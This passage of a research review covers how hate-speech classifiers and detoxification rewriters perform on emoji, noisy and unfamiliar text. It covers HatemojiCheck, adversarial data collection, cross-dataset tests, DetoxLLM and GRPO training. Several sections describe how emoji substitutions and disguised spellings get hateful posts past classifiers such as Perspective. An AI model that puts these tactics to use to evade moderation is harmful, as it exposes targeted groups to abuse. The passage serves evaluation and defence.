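The omission of lexicon words also matters. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) removed tokens from tweets in the same collection and measured how much the classifier's probability for the correct label fell. If removing a word lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the word was worth one bit. By this measure, racial and homophobic slurs were the top indicators of hate speech. The classifier relies mostly on the words one would expect, though punctuation may change close decisions.

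A person has to judge whether a cue is legitimate, because neither masking nor PMI can determine that. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) labelled a small set of strongly correlated words as spurious or genuine by hand, then used matched sentences to train a second classifier to sort the rest. Whether "rt" and "@" are legitimate cues would depend on the platform.

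### HatemojiCheck

Emoji have been tested more carefully. HatemojiCheck, the test suite in *Hatemoji*, has 3,930 short English test cases, of which 2,126 are hateful sentences with emoji. The researchers first read earlier work and sorted 3,295 tweets to see how people use emoji to express hate. They then wrote 88 templates and filled them with 36 emoji and six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. Three annotators checked every label, and the researchers replaced 119 cases that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

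The remaining 1,804 cases are small edits of the hateful ones. In 588, the researchers deleted the emoji or replaced it with a word. In 902, they made the sentence positive, for example by changing "hate" to "love", and in 314 they changed the target to something unprotected, such as accountants or pizza. The emoji and no-emoji versions share templates but don't match one to one, because a single word such as "harm" may stand for several weapon emoji.

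The suite tests seven functions, or specific things a classifier should be able to do. The table gives two classifiers' accuracy on each. One is Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5. The other is an academic model based on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. It was trained on 11 hate speech datasets and four rounds of text that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it, but this data contained few emoji.

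| Function | What the emoji does | Emoji cases | Perspective, with emoji | Perspective, without | Academic model, with emoji | Academic model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb swap | Replaces a threatening verb | 300 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Identity swap | Replaces the group's name | 120 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Descriptor swap | Replaces an insult or an expression of disgust | 260 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
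| Double swap | Replaces two of these parts | 288 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Append | Makes a neutral sentence hateful | 288 | 0.73 | 0.35* | 0.69 | 0.48* |
| Positive confounder | Adds a cheerful note to a hateful sentence | 440 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Disguised words | Obscures part of a hateful word | 430 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

*Without the emoji, these sentences are harmless, so the right answer changes.

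People also use emoji deliberately to get hateful words past classifiers, which is the reason for the last function.

Detection fell most when an emoji stood for the group. Perspective caught 98% of hateful sentences that named a group in words, but only 14% of those that used an emoji for it and none of the double swaps. Replacing only the verb or the insult with an emoji reduced detection much less.

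Perspective seems to have reacted mainly to the group's name, which would explain why it missed the hate when an emoji hid that name. It still flagged 80% of the sentences when the researchers replaced a violent verb emoji with a friendly one, but only 6% when they kept the violent emoji and changed the target to an unprotected one, such as bigots. Ramponi and Tonelli found the same reliance on identity words, but here it causes missed hate as well as false alarms. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time* explains that language models process emoji as characters, not pictures, so they can't recognise from its appearance that a symbol depicts a group of people.

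About 68% of the test cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 0.68. Perspective's accuracy was 0.69, though its results depend on the threshold. The two BERT classifiers discussed earlier did worse than that program, at 0.58 and 0.55. Emoji can't be the whole reason, because the classifiers reached only 0.63 and 0.60 on HateCheck, an earlier suite of 3,728 test cases without emoji. *Hatemoji* doesn't break down their results by function.

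The researchers deliberately kept the sentences simple, and they point out that a high score would show only that a classifier lacks these particular weaknesses. A low score on one function doesn't show how often real posts use that construction. The counts of 120 identity swaps and 440 positive confounders depend on how many templates and emoji the researchers chose, not on how common each pattern is on Twitter.

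The share of hateful tweets that contain emoji roughly limits how much emoji can lower a classifier's recall. In the collection of 99,996 tweets from which Ramponi and Tonelli took their Twitter posts, that share is 14.7%, so recall would fall by at most 14.7 percentage points if a classifier missed every one of those tweets because of the emoji. In Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the limit would be 7.4 points. Both collections are from 2018 or earlier, when emoji were less common on Twitter. Davidson and colleagues also searched for listed words, which misses hateful tweets where an emoji replaces the word. The limit could therefore be higher on a platform today. It also leaves out false alarms, which emoji can cause too.

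### Retraining on HatemojiBuild

The researchers collected a second dataset, HatemojiBuild, to see whether training could fix these weaknesses. For three weeks, ten trained annotators wrote realistic posts with at least one emoji, trying to make the academic model misclassify them. Two other annotators checked each post's label, and an expert settled disagreements. The writer then reversed the correct label with a minimal edit, changing either the emoji or a few words. Including both versions makes a model less likely to treat any one emoji as a sign of hate.

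At the end of each week, the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far, and the annotators then had to fool the new version. The three rounds produced 5,912 examples (1,994, 1,966 and 1,952), split about equally between hateful and harmless. In the first round, the annotators fooled the model with more than 60% of their original posts. Their success rate fell by 24 percentage points in the second round and by only one more point in the third. Early on, they often replaced group names with emoji. By the last round, the model had learned to recognise this, and they turned to irony and mockery.

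The first round brought nearly all the improvement:

| Version of the academic model | F1, emoji posts from HatemojiBuild | F1, text-only posts | Accuracy, HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| After round 1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| After round 3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The gain on HatemojiBuild's own test posts is partly due to how they were chosen. Many of the first-round posts were included because the original model got them wrong, so it was bound to score badly on them. HatemojiCheck is a fairer comparison because the researchers wrote it before the first round and different annotators checked it. On HatemojiCheck, one round of retraining raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.83 on identity swaps and from 0.03 to 0.79 on double swaps. That round contained about 2,000 examples. The researchers used 1,595 of them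 for training and counted each one 100 times to give it more weight. They trained each model only once, so the small differences between later rounds may be due to chance.

*Hatemoji* reports that the accuracy gap between sentences with and without emoji shrank from 22 percentage points to 4 after the first round of retraining. These averages include the append function, where removing the emoji reverses the correct answer and most classifiers do badly on the emoji-free version. Without that function, the gap fell from about 26 points to 11, a reduction of more than half.

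The append sentences are more useful for seeing what the model learned. Each is a neutral statement, such as one saying that a new manager belongs to a certain group, with a negative emoji, no emoji or a positive one. Only the version with the negative emoji is hateful. The table gives the share of each version that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Negative emoji | No emoji | Positive emoji |
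|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 73% | 65% | 53% |
| Academic model, before retraining | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| Academic model, after round 1 | 99% | 55% | 15% |

The emoji had some effect on Perspective and the original academic model, but both flagged about half or more of the sentences whatever the emoji. After retraining, the emoji made far more difference. But the retrained model still flagged 55% of the plain neutral sentences, so it was still reacting to group names.

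The academic model also began to make new mistakes after retraining. Before retraining, it wrongly flagged 2% of sentences that expressed love for a group represented by an emoji. After the first round it flagged 22%, which suggests that it had started to treat those emoji as it already treated the words for those groups. The rate fell to 7% by the end of the third round. The model's accuracy on hateful sentences with a cheerful emoji fell from 1.00 to 0.85 after the first round, then rose to 0.89.

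### Newer models

Classifiers have changed a great deal since HatemojiCheck came out in 2021. Several guard models from 2023 and 2024 have F1 scores above 0.85 on HatemojiBuild's test posts, compared with 0.77 for the best retrained model in *Hatemoji*. This suggests that newer models handle emoji much better, though the posts have been public for years and could have been in their training data. A single F1 score also doesn't show how a model's predictions change when the emoji are removed.

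Recent comparisons leave that question open. On the leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 has an F1 of 90 on more than 30,000 English prompts, but there is no separate score for emoji. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guard models on 79,331 samples from four datasets, none of which tests emoji. *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025) covers emoji in offensive tweets, but its experiment uses a language model to replace the emoji.

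Researchers still use template tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) runs HateCheck on four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to test whether a model judges the same sentence differently when only the target group changes. HateCheck suits this question because 421 of its templates appear in identical form for all seven of its groups, but it contains no emoji. None of these studies repeats HatemojiCheck's function-by-function comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, so Perspective's score of zero on double swaps may not describe current systems.

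### Links

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of links. The nearest evidence is that "[url]" was not among the top ten tokens for hate on any of the four platforms Ramponi and Tonelli studied. Links were therefore probably not a strong sign of hate in those datasets, but they could have had other effects.

A link might instead be a sign of a harmless post. News outlets, shops and automated accounts post a lot of links, and a classifier that learned this pattern could miss an insult because a link followed it. Ramponi and Tonelli's ranking could not have shown this, since they scored tokens only for the hateful class and set negative associations to zero. They had also discarded the tweets labelled as spam, which probably contained many links, and removed duplicate posts, many of which differed only in their links. Because they replaced every link with the same placeholder,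 their results don't show how a long string of random characters affects a classifier that receives raw text.

Researchers could test the effect of links directly by taking hateful and harmless posts without links, adding a raw address to one copy of each and a placeholder to another, and comparing the classifier's scores for the three versions. Adding a random word of similar length to a fourth copy would show whether any change came from the link or just from the extra text. Choosing the addresses would be the difficult part, because a link to a news story can change what a post means, in which case a different score might be correct.

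## Classifiers tested on datasets they were not trained on

Researchers often measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar text by training it on one labelled dataset, testing it on another and comparing the result with its in-domain score. Datasets rarely share labels, so researchers usually reduce the labels to two classes, harmful and harmless. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) does this with sixteen datasets and acknowledges that putting hate, offensiveness and abuse in one class is a simplification that affects comparisons between datasets.

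The first tests found large drops in performance. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2018 study in which two neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-averaged F1 (out of 100), and a 2019 study in which BERT lost between 2 and 30 points. Both results come from training on one set of tweets and testing on another, so a change of platform can't explain the drops.

### Topic and author bias

Two studies from 2019 looked for the reasons. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained FastText, a simple word-based classifier, on six datasets. One was a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, which should have made the dataset difficult, yet FastText reached an F1 of 80.5.

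Much of that score came from the tweets' topics. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the resulting tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the in-domain F1 to 74.7.

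Another problem was that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the same dataset (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019, *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*). A program that only recognised those two users would have a macro F1 of 87.

Arango and colleagues re-examined two neural classifiers with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 on this data. For both, information from the test tweets had leaked into training. The first classifier had learned its word vectors from the whole dataset. The second classifier's developers had copied hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. The table shows how macro F1 changed as the tests became stricter.

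| Test | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| No leak from the test tweets | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| A different set of tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first two rows average over three classes and the last two over two, so they aren't strictly comparable. Keeping users apart is also a harsh test here because one person wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, so the classifiers had to learn about racism almost entirely from that person's tweets. The last row, which uses tweets about immigrants and women from a 2019 competition, doesn't have this problem, but both classifiers still found only about 13% of the hateful ones.

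Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. On the competition tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one classifier and 62 for the other. But macro F1 rose by only four and seven points, because both classifiers now flagged most of the harmless tweets as well. The new training data also had a higher share of hateful tweets (42% instead of 32%), which may explain part of the change.

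Wiegand and colleagues also tested their classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on. In the table, "Founta" is a set of tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released in 2018, and "Waseem" is the set with the football tweets. The last column gives the score of a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Training data | Test data | F1 | F1 when trained on the test dataset |
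|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Founta tweets | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Founta tweets | Wikipedia comments | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Founta tweets | Waseem tweets | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| Waseem tweets | Founta tweets | 60.9 | 87.3 |
| Wikipedia comments | Facebook posts | 62.5 | 70.4 |

The last column matters because some datasets are hard for any classifier. The Wikipedia classifier scored almost 26 points lower on Facebook posts than on Wikipedia comments, but only 8 points lower than a classifier trained on the Facebook posts.

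By this measure, classifiers lost only 1.5 points when moved from Wikipedia to the Founta tweets, but 16 points in one direction and 26 in the other when moved between the two sets of tweets. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. The Wikipedia and Founta datasets both began as random samples, to which researchers added more abusive examples, and about three quarters of the abuse in each is explicit.

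Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that this comparison mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of the text's source. They drew samples of 20,000 comments each from a large Wikipedia dataset and a large dataset from Civil Comments, a comment system for news sites. Some samples were random, and others contained only comments with topic words such as "immigration" or "feminism". Topic sampling lowered the F1 for abusive comments from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments. The difference between the two sources was larger, at 32 points for the random samples. Sampling therefore affects the scores, but it probably doesn't account for all the differences that Wiegand and colleagues found.

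### From Wikipedia comments to tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, looked at which kinds of harm a classifier misses. They trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or normal, then tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets. Its accuracy for each class was less encouraging than its macro F1 of 0.90, which suggests that it transferred very well.

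| Class | Source | Tweets | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Founta | 53,851 | 96% |
| Abusive | Founta | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | Founta | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | Waseem | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | Waseem | 3,430 | 26% |

Abusive tweets make up 72% of the harmful ones, so they dominate the overall score. The classifier missed about seven in ten of the racist and sexist tweets.

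This pattern is evidence against platform noise as the main cause of the errors. All five classes consist of tweets, and the normal, abusive and hateful tweets come from a single collection. If links, handles and emoji were the main obstacle, accuracy should have been poor on abusive and normal tweets too.

Definitions and content explain the pattern better. The Wikipedia annotators used a broad definition of toxicity, much like Jigsaw's and close to Founta and colleagues' definition of abuse. Racism and sexism are narrower categories with relatively few examples in the Wikipedia data. The classifier did recognise racist and sexist tweets that were full of swearing. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used software to sort the texts into 20 topics. In the topic that was mostly profanity, the classifier caught at least 99% of the tweets in each harmful class.

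Noise could still affect the classifier's decision when the wording gives only weak evidence of harm. The classifier might flag a swear word whatever surrounds it, but a long link might change its decision on a stereotype expressed in everyday words. The experiment can't rule this out, because it did not compare the same tweets with and without noise.

Eleven of the 20 topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles, and they covered 54% of the comments. When the researchers removed the harmless comments on these topics from the training data, accuracy improved in all five classes, for example from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets and from 35% to 40% on racist ones. Changing only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments improved accuracy on some classes but reduced it on others.

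One of the eleven topics consisted of parts of web addresses, such as "http", "www" and "org". The original classifier may therefore have learned to treat links as a sign of a harmless comment, as suggested earlier for tweets. But the researchers removed this topic along with the other ten, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to links.

### Finding the toxic words

*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) covers a different task, marking the words that make a text toxic. It uses comments from Civil Comments and posts from Twitter and Gab. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, calculated from the characters each system marked. The systems were given texts already known to be toxic.

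| Method | Posts, trained on posts | Posts, trained on comments | Comments, trained on comments | Comments, trained on posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list built from the training data | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Published word list, short version | 47.4 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Published word list, long version | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

BERT was easily the best on the dataset it was trained on, but both versions of the published word list beat it on the other dataset. The published lists needed no training, so they had no in-domain advantage to lose. Word lists built from one dataset did even worse than BERT on the other, so the published lists' advantage did not come simply from matching words.

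The published lists also made many mistakes, such as finding "lame" inside "blame". When a BERT classifier first decided whether each text was toxic, the lists' lead shrank to four or five points. Schouten and colleagues note that language models transfer better when classifying whole messages, so the result isn't a reason to replace safety classifiers with word lists.

BERT's performance also dropped more when it was trained on posts and tested on comments than when it was trained on comments and tested on posts. News comments should contain fewer handles, hashtags and retweet markers than tweets, so if noise in the test data were the main cause, the drop should have been larger on the posts.

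### Harder splits of a single dataset

Performance can drop sharply even when the training and test posts come from the same dataset. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) divided existing datasets so that a model's embeddings of the test posts would be unlike those of the training posts. They trained a model on the task and recorded its embedding of each post, which places similar posts close together, and grouped the posts into clusters. In the harder of their two methods, the test set consists of the cluster farthest from the others and its nearest neighbours. It contains 10% of the posts and has the same mix of classes as the training set, so prevalence stays fixed.

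On a Reddit dataset, four models had F1 scores of about 82 for hate when the researchers split the posts at random. With the harder split, most scores were between 0 and 25. On HateXplain, the dataset of Twitter and Gab posts that Schouten and colleagues also used, performance fell to or below that of random guessing.

The models had still learned the task, because they did about as well as conventionally trained models on a separate random sample of HateXplain posts. Splits made with one model were also hard for the others, so the difficulty wasn't specific to one model's embeddings.

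Züfle and colleagues then checked which visible properties of a split were correlated with a larger loss. A different balance of Twitter and Gab posts between training and test data had almost no correlation with the loss (0.05). On HateXplain, losses were larger when the test posts contained more rare words (a correlation of 0.44) and when they shared fewer words with the training posts. Rare words might include slang and creative spelling, which would slightly support the idea that noise increases the loss, but on Reddit the correlation with rare words was only 0.13 and not statistically significant.

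These splits are designed to be close to a worst case, and Züfle and colleagues warn against using them to estimate performance on real platforms. The results still show that a classifier can fail badly on posts with the same source, labelling rules and share of hateful posts as its training data.

### From OLID to MLMA

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (July 2026), Ren, Zhao and colleagues tried to divide the loss into parts. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of 13,203 English tweets labelled as offensive or not, and tested it on MLMA, a collection of English, French and Arabic tweets. MLMA has several labels for hostility, such as "abusive", "hateful" and "disrespectful". The researchers counted a tweet as harmless only if its sole label was "normal".

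They reasoned that between OLID and the English part of MLMA only the dataset changes, while between the English part and the others the language changes too. If S is the macro F1 on a test set and L is French or Arabic, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{dataset}} = S_{\text{OLID}} - S_{\text{MLMA, English}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{language}}(L) = S_{\text{MLMA, English}} - S_{\text{MLMA},\,L}$$

The classifier scored 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets, compared with 0.366 on its French tweets and 0.254 on its Arabic ones. Changing the dataset therefore lowered the score by 0.364, while changing the language from English lowered it by 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between the datasets, mainly in how people labelled them, matter much more than language. MLMA's creators searched for words about identity and labelled many indirect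 insults as offensive, whereas OLID has more open profanity.

However, the dataset effect includes a large change in the share of tweets that are offensive, which affects macro F1. That share is about a third in OLID's training set and 88% in MLMA's English test set. On OLID, the classifier caught 67.9% of offensive tweets and, judging by its macro F1, wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the others. The table shows what it would have scored on MLMA with the same two rates, and what a program that flagged every tweet would have scored.

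| MLMA test set | Share offensive | Actual macro F1 | Macro F1 if only prevalence had changed | Macro F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 0.431 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| French | 79.6% | 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 72.7% | 0.254 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

By this estimate, prevalence accounts for about half of the dataset effect. It also makes the language effect look too small, because the French and Arabic test sets are more balanced and should have been easier to score well on. Relative to the fourth column, the classifier lost 0.18 on English, 0.32 on French and 0.47 on Arabic. For Arabic, the extra loss that comes with the change of language is 0.29, which is larger than the loss on English. The conclusion that the dataset matters more than the language therefore depends on counting prevalence as part of the dataset effect.

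Ren and colleagues also measured how adapting the classifier affected its score on OLID. Further training on 500 MLMA tweets in one language raised its score to 0.510 on English, 0.608 on French and 0.684 on Arabic, but lowered its OLID score to 0.435, 0.530 and 0.655 respectively. After the English training, the OLID score varied widely across three runs (0.371, 0.686 and 0.248). Training on OLID and all three languages together gave similar gains and lowered the OLID score by only 0.03 to 0.04.

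The researchers argue that class balance is the main factor in how well a classifier transfers between languages, because the gains from extra training were largest for Arabic, the most balanced set, and smallest for English. But Arabic also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve.

### Several differences at once

Newer classifiers still perform unevenly across datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in *PersonaHate*, including Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, which had the highest F1 of the four on HateBenchSet (85.3) and the lowest on Measuring Hate Speech (55.5). Language models wrote the texts in HateBenchSet, while Measuring Hate Speech contains real comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Platform noise may not fully explain the gap, because Llama Guard 3 scored 79.9 on HateXplain, whose posts come from Twitter and Gab. Measuring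 Hate Speech also differs in its labels, because researchers have to convert its continuous severity scores into two classes.

Most pairs of datasets differ in topic and sampling as well as in platform and labels, so testing a classifier on a new dataset can't by itself show how much of the drop in performance is due to links, handles or emoji. Researchers can favour one explanation on other grounds. For instance, *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers overfit to each dataset's own definition of hate speech.

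A small drop doesn't prove that noise is harmless either. The Wikipedia classifier may have done well on the Founta tweets because their abuse is mostly explicit, which could have offset some errors caused by noise. When a classifier is both trained and tested on tweets, noise may already have lowered its in-domain score, so the drop from that score to its score on another dataset would understate the harm from noise.

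## Rewriters tested on platforms they were not trained on

A rewriter can fail on an unfamiliar post by leaving an insult in, changing the meaning or producing broken text. As with classifiers, testing on a new platform changes the topics, wording and amount of noise all at once. But researchers score rewriters separately for non-toxicity (STA), similarity to the original (SIM) and fluency (FL), so they can compare the scores for some clues about what went wrong.

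### ParaDetox and DetoxLLM

Later studies often use the ParaDetox model as their baseline. Logacheva and colleagues built it by training BART, a language model that reads a whole text before writing a new one, on toxic sentences paired with civil versions written by people. The training and test sentences both come from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, so a good test score doesn't show that the model works on other platforms.

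Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, tried to fill this gap with a system called DetoxLLM. They gathered up to 3,000 labelled texts from each of ten sources: Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit, Gab, Stormfront, Fox News, HateCheck, conversations with chatbots, and two collections of comments, one from Facebook and YouTube and one from YouTube and Reddit. A June 2023 version of ChatGPT then wrote a civil version of every toxic text and a toxic version of every harmless one, so some of the toxic texts in the data are synthetic.

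What counts as toxic varies between platforms, so the researchers filtered the pairs with six classifiers, each trained on a different source. They kept a pair only if at least one classifier labelled the toxic text toxic and all six labelled the civil text non-toxic, which left 16,212 of the 22,614 pairs. They trained only on the 6,712 pairs from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, to match ParaDetox, and tested on the other seven sources. The test sources were not entirely new to the system, because one contains Reddit comments and four of the six filtering classifiers were trained on test sources.

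The final DetoxLLM model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. It explains why a text is toxic, then rewrites it. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the seven test sources.

| Rewriter | Training pairs | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox model (BART) | Human-written | 67.9 | 82.2 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| BART | ChatGPT | 88.7 | 65.9 | 98.1 | 57.9 |
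| Llama 2 | Human-written | 73.2 | 84.5 | 98.2 | 60.3 |
| DetoxLLM (Llama 2) | ChatGPT, with explanations | 95.9 | 58.1 | 98.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2, chat version | None | 97.9 | 20.5 | 99.1 | 19.9 |

With the ChatGPT pairs, both BART and Llama 2 removed more toxicity but kept less of the meaning, the same trade-off that *LLM in the Loop* found with other machine-written pairs. J rose by 7.6 points for BART but fell by 5.5 for Llama 2. Khondaker and colleagues still prefer DetoxLLM because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few alterations.

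Human raters also graded DetoxLLM's rewrites higher than the ParaDetox model's. Four fluent English speakers graded outputs for 200 texts, with two people grading each text. For texts that could be detoxified, they gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites, 65.6% of those from BART trained on ChatGPT pairs, and 40.6% of the ParaDetox model's. Khondaker and colleagues don't report this figure for the model with the highest J, Llama 2 trained on the human pairs.

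The results vary a great deal between sources:

| Test source | ParaDetox model, STA | DetoxLLM, STA | ParaDetox model, J | DetoxLLM, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 24.0 | 95.7 | 20.6 | 54.1 |
| YouTube and Reddit | 44.0 | 97.8 | 29.6 | 53.3 |
| Fox News | 78.0 | 95.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Facebook and YouTube | 79.0 | 98.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Gab | 80.0 | 97.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| Chatbot conversations | 82.0 | 92.3 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
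| Stormfront | 88.0 | 93.5 | 68.4 | 55.1 |

DetoxLLM's lead in average J comes from the sources in the top two rows. On the other five sources, the ParaDetox model averages 60.4 and DetoxLLM 55.3. Judging from the percentages, each source probably supplied no more than about 100 test texts, so a gap of a few points on any one source could be due to chance.

The ParaDetox model had a J of 68.3 on its own test set, so by this measure it did no worse on Stormfront. It did worst on HateCheck, whose template sentences contain no links, handles or emoji, although its designers deliberately misspelled some. Platform noise therefore can't be the main reason for the model's largest drop. The kind of toxicity is a more likely reason. A sentence made of "I hate" and a group's name has no swear word to delete, and the ParaDetox dataset mostly leaves out sentences whose content is itself the insult.

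### Disguised words, handles and links in DetoxLLM

To test one kind of noise directly, Khondaker and colleagues wrote 15 texts in which symbols or odd spellings disguised the offensive words, and checked the rewrites by hand. The ParaDetox model produced a civil rewrite with the same meaning for 2 of the texts, BART trained on ChatGPT pairs for 8, and DetoxLLM for 12. The ParaDetox model usually left the disguised word in the text. The test did not include undisguised versions for comparison, but the ParaDetox model removes most ordinary swear words, so the disguises probably caused many of its failures.

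The ChatGPT pairs do not treat handles and links consistently. In one published example, the tweet begins with a retweet marker and a handle, but the civil version has neither. In another, the civil version drops a link placeholder along with the insult. Two other examples, in which ChatGPT wrote the toxic version from a civil original, keep a public figure's handle in both versions. A model trained on such data has no clear rule to learn for when to keep a handle.

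### Texts that have no civil version

Some posts, such as "You are worthless", have no civil version with the same meaning. Khondaker and colleagues kept such texts in their data, so DetoxLLM learned to produce a civil text even when it could not preserve the meaning. They therefore added a detector that compares the original with the rewrite and warns the user if the meaning has changed. The detector is a BERT classifier trained on ChatGPT's judgements of whether each original and its rewrite meant the same thing.

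The researchers tested the detector on two groups of sentence pairs. One group came from ParaDetox, where people had confirmed that the rewrites kept the original meaning. The other consisted of machine rewrites of sentences that ParaDetox workers had marked as impossible to detoxify, and the researchers assumed that all of these changed the meaning. The detector was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best of six existing paraphrase detectors. Both groups are based on ParaDetox sentences, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles noisy posts. It might wrongly flag a rewrite that drops a link, or miss the change in meaning when a rewriter deletes a handle that was the subject of the sentence.

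### Filtered fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that would need fewer human-written pairs and work better on unfamiliar text. They took two language models already trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and trained each further in two stages.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on a small, filtered sample. Yu and colleagues drew 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, or 2,186, and used embeddings to measure the similarity between the two sentences in each pair. They kept the 2,011 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5, reasoning that the rewrites in the other pairs had drifted from the original meaning.

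The second stage uses all the toxic sentences in the training set, without their human rewrites. The model writes four candidate rewrites of each sentence, and each candidate receives a reward:

$$R(s,o) = \lambda\cdot \mathrm{NonToxic}(o) + \mathrm{Sim}(s,o)$$

Here s is the toxic sentence and o is the candidate. NonToxic is the probability that the candidate is harmless, according to a BERT classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for this purpose, and Sim is the similarity between the embeddings of s and o. They set λ to 5, so a gain of 0.1 in NonToxic counts as much as a gain of 0.5 in Sim.

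The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the candidates for the same sentence with each other. It subtracts their mean reward μ from each reward and divides by their standard deviation σ, which gives each candidate j an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Invented numbers show how this works for one sentence:

| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
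|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the sentence | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.68 |
| Uses a milder insult | 0.70 | 0.90 | 4.40 | +0.16 |
| Makes a vague polite remark | 0.98 | 0.40 | 5.30 | +0.73 |
| Deletes the insult | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.40 | +0.79 |

GRPO makes tokens from candidates with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from the other candidates less likely. In this example, the vague remark does almost as well as the careful deletion because λ is large. If all four candidates earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the sentence.

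Two further terms stop the model from changing too much. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability after the first stage. GRPO clips r to a narrow range, so moving a token's probability beyond that range doesn't improve the training objective. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to r − 1 − log r, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

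Both stages seem to be necessary. When Yu and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama without the first stage, J on the ParaDetox test set was only 52.7, and the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 sentences. Smaller differences in their results are harder to trust, because chance may account for a few points. J was 67.6 without any filter and 69.6 with a similarity threshold of 0.5, which removed the 175 least similar pairs. But with a threshold of 0.4, which removed only 92 pairs, J fell to 64.5, and it's not obvious why.

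### Results on two unfamiliar datasets

Yu and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on samples from DetoxLLM's data and from another detoxification dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The table also includes YOPO, a smaller rewriter from 2024 that was trained on ParaDetox and tends to change very little of the text. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on all the ParaDetox pairs. Scores are out of 100.

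| Rewriter | ParaDetox, STA | ParaDetox, J | DetoxLLM set, STA | DetoxLLM set, J | Hugging Face set, STA | Hugging Face set, J |
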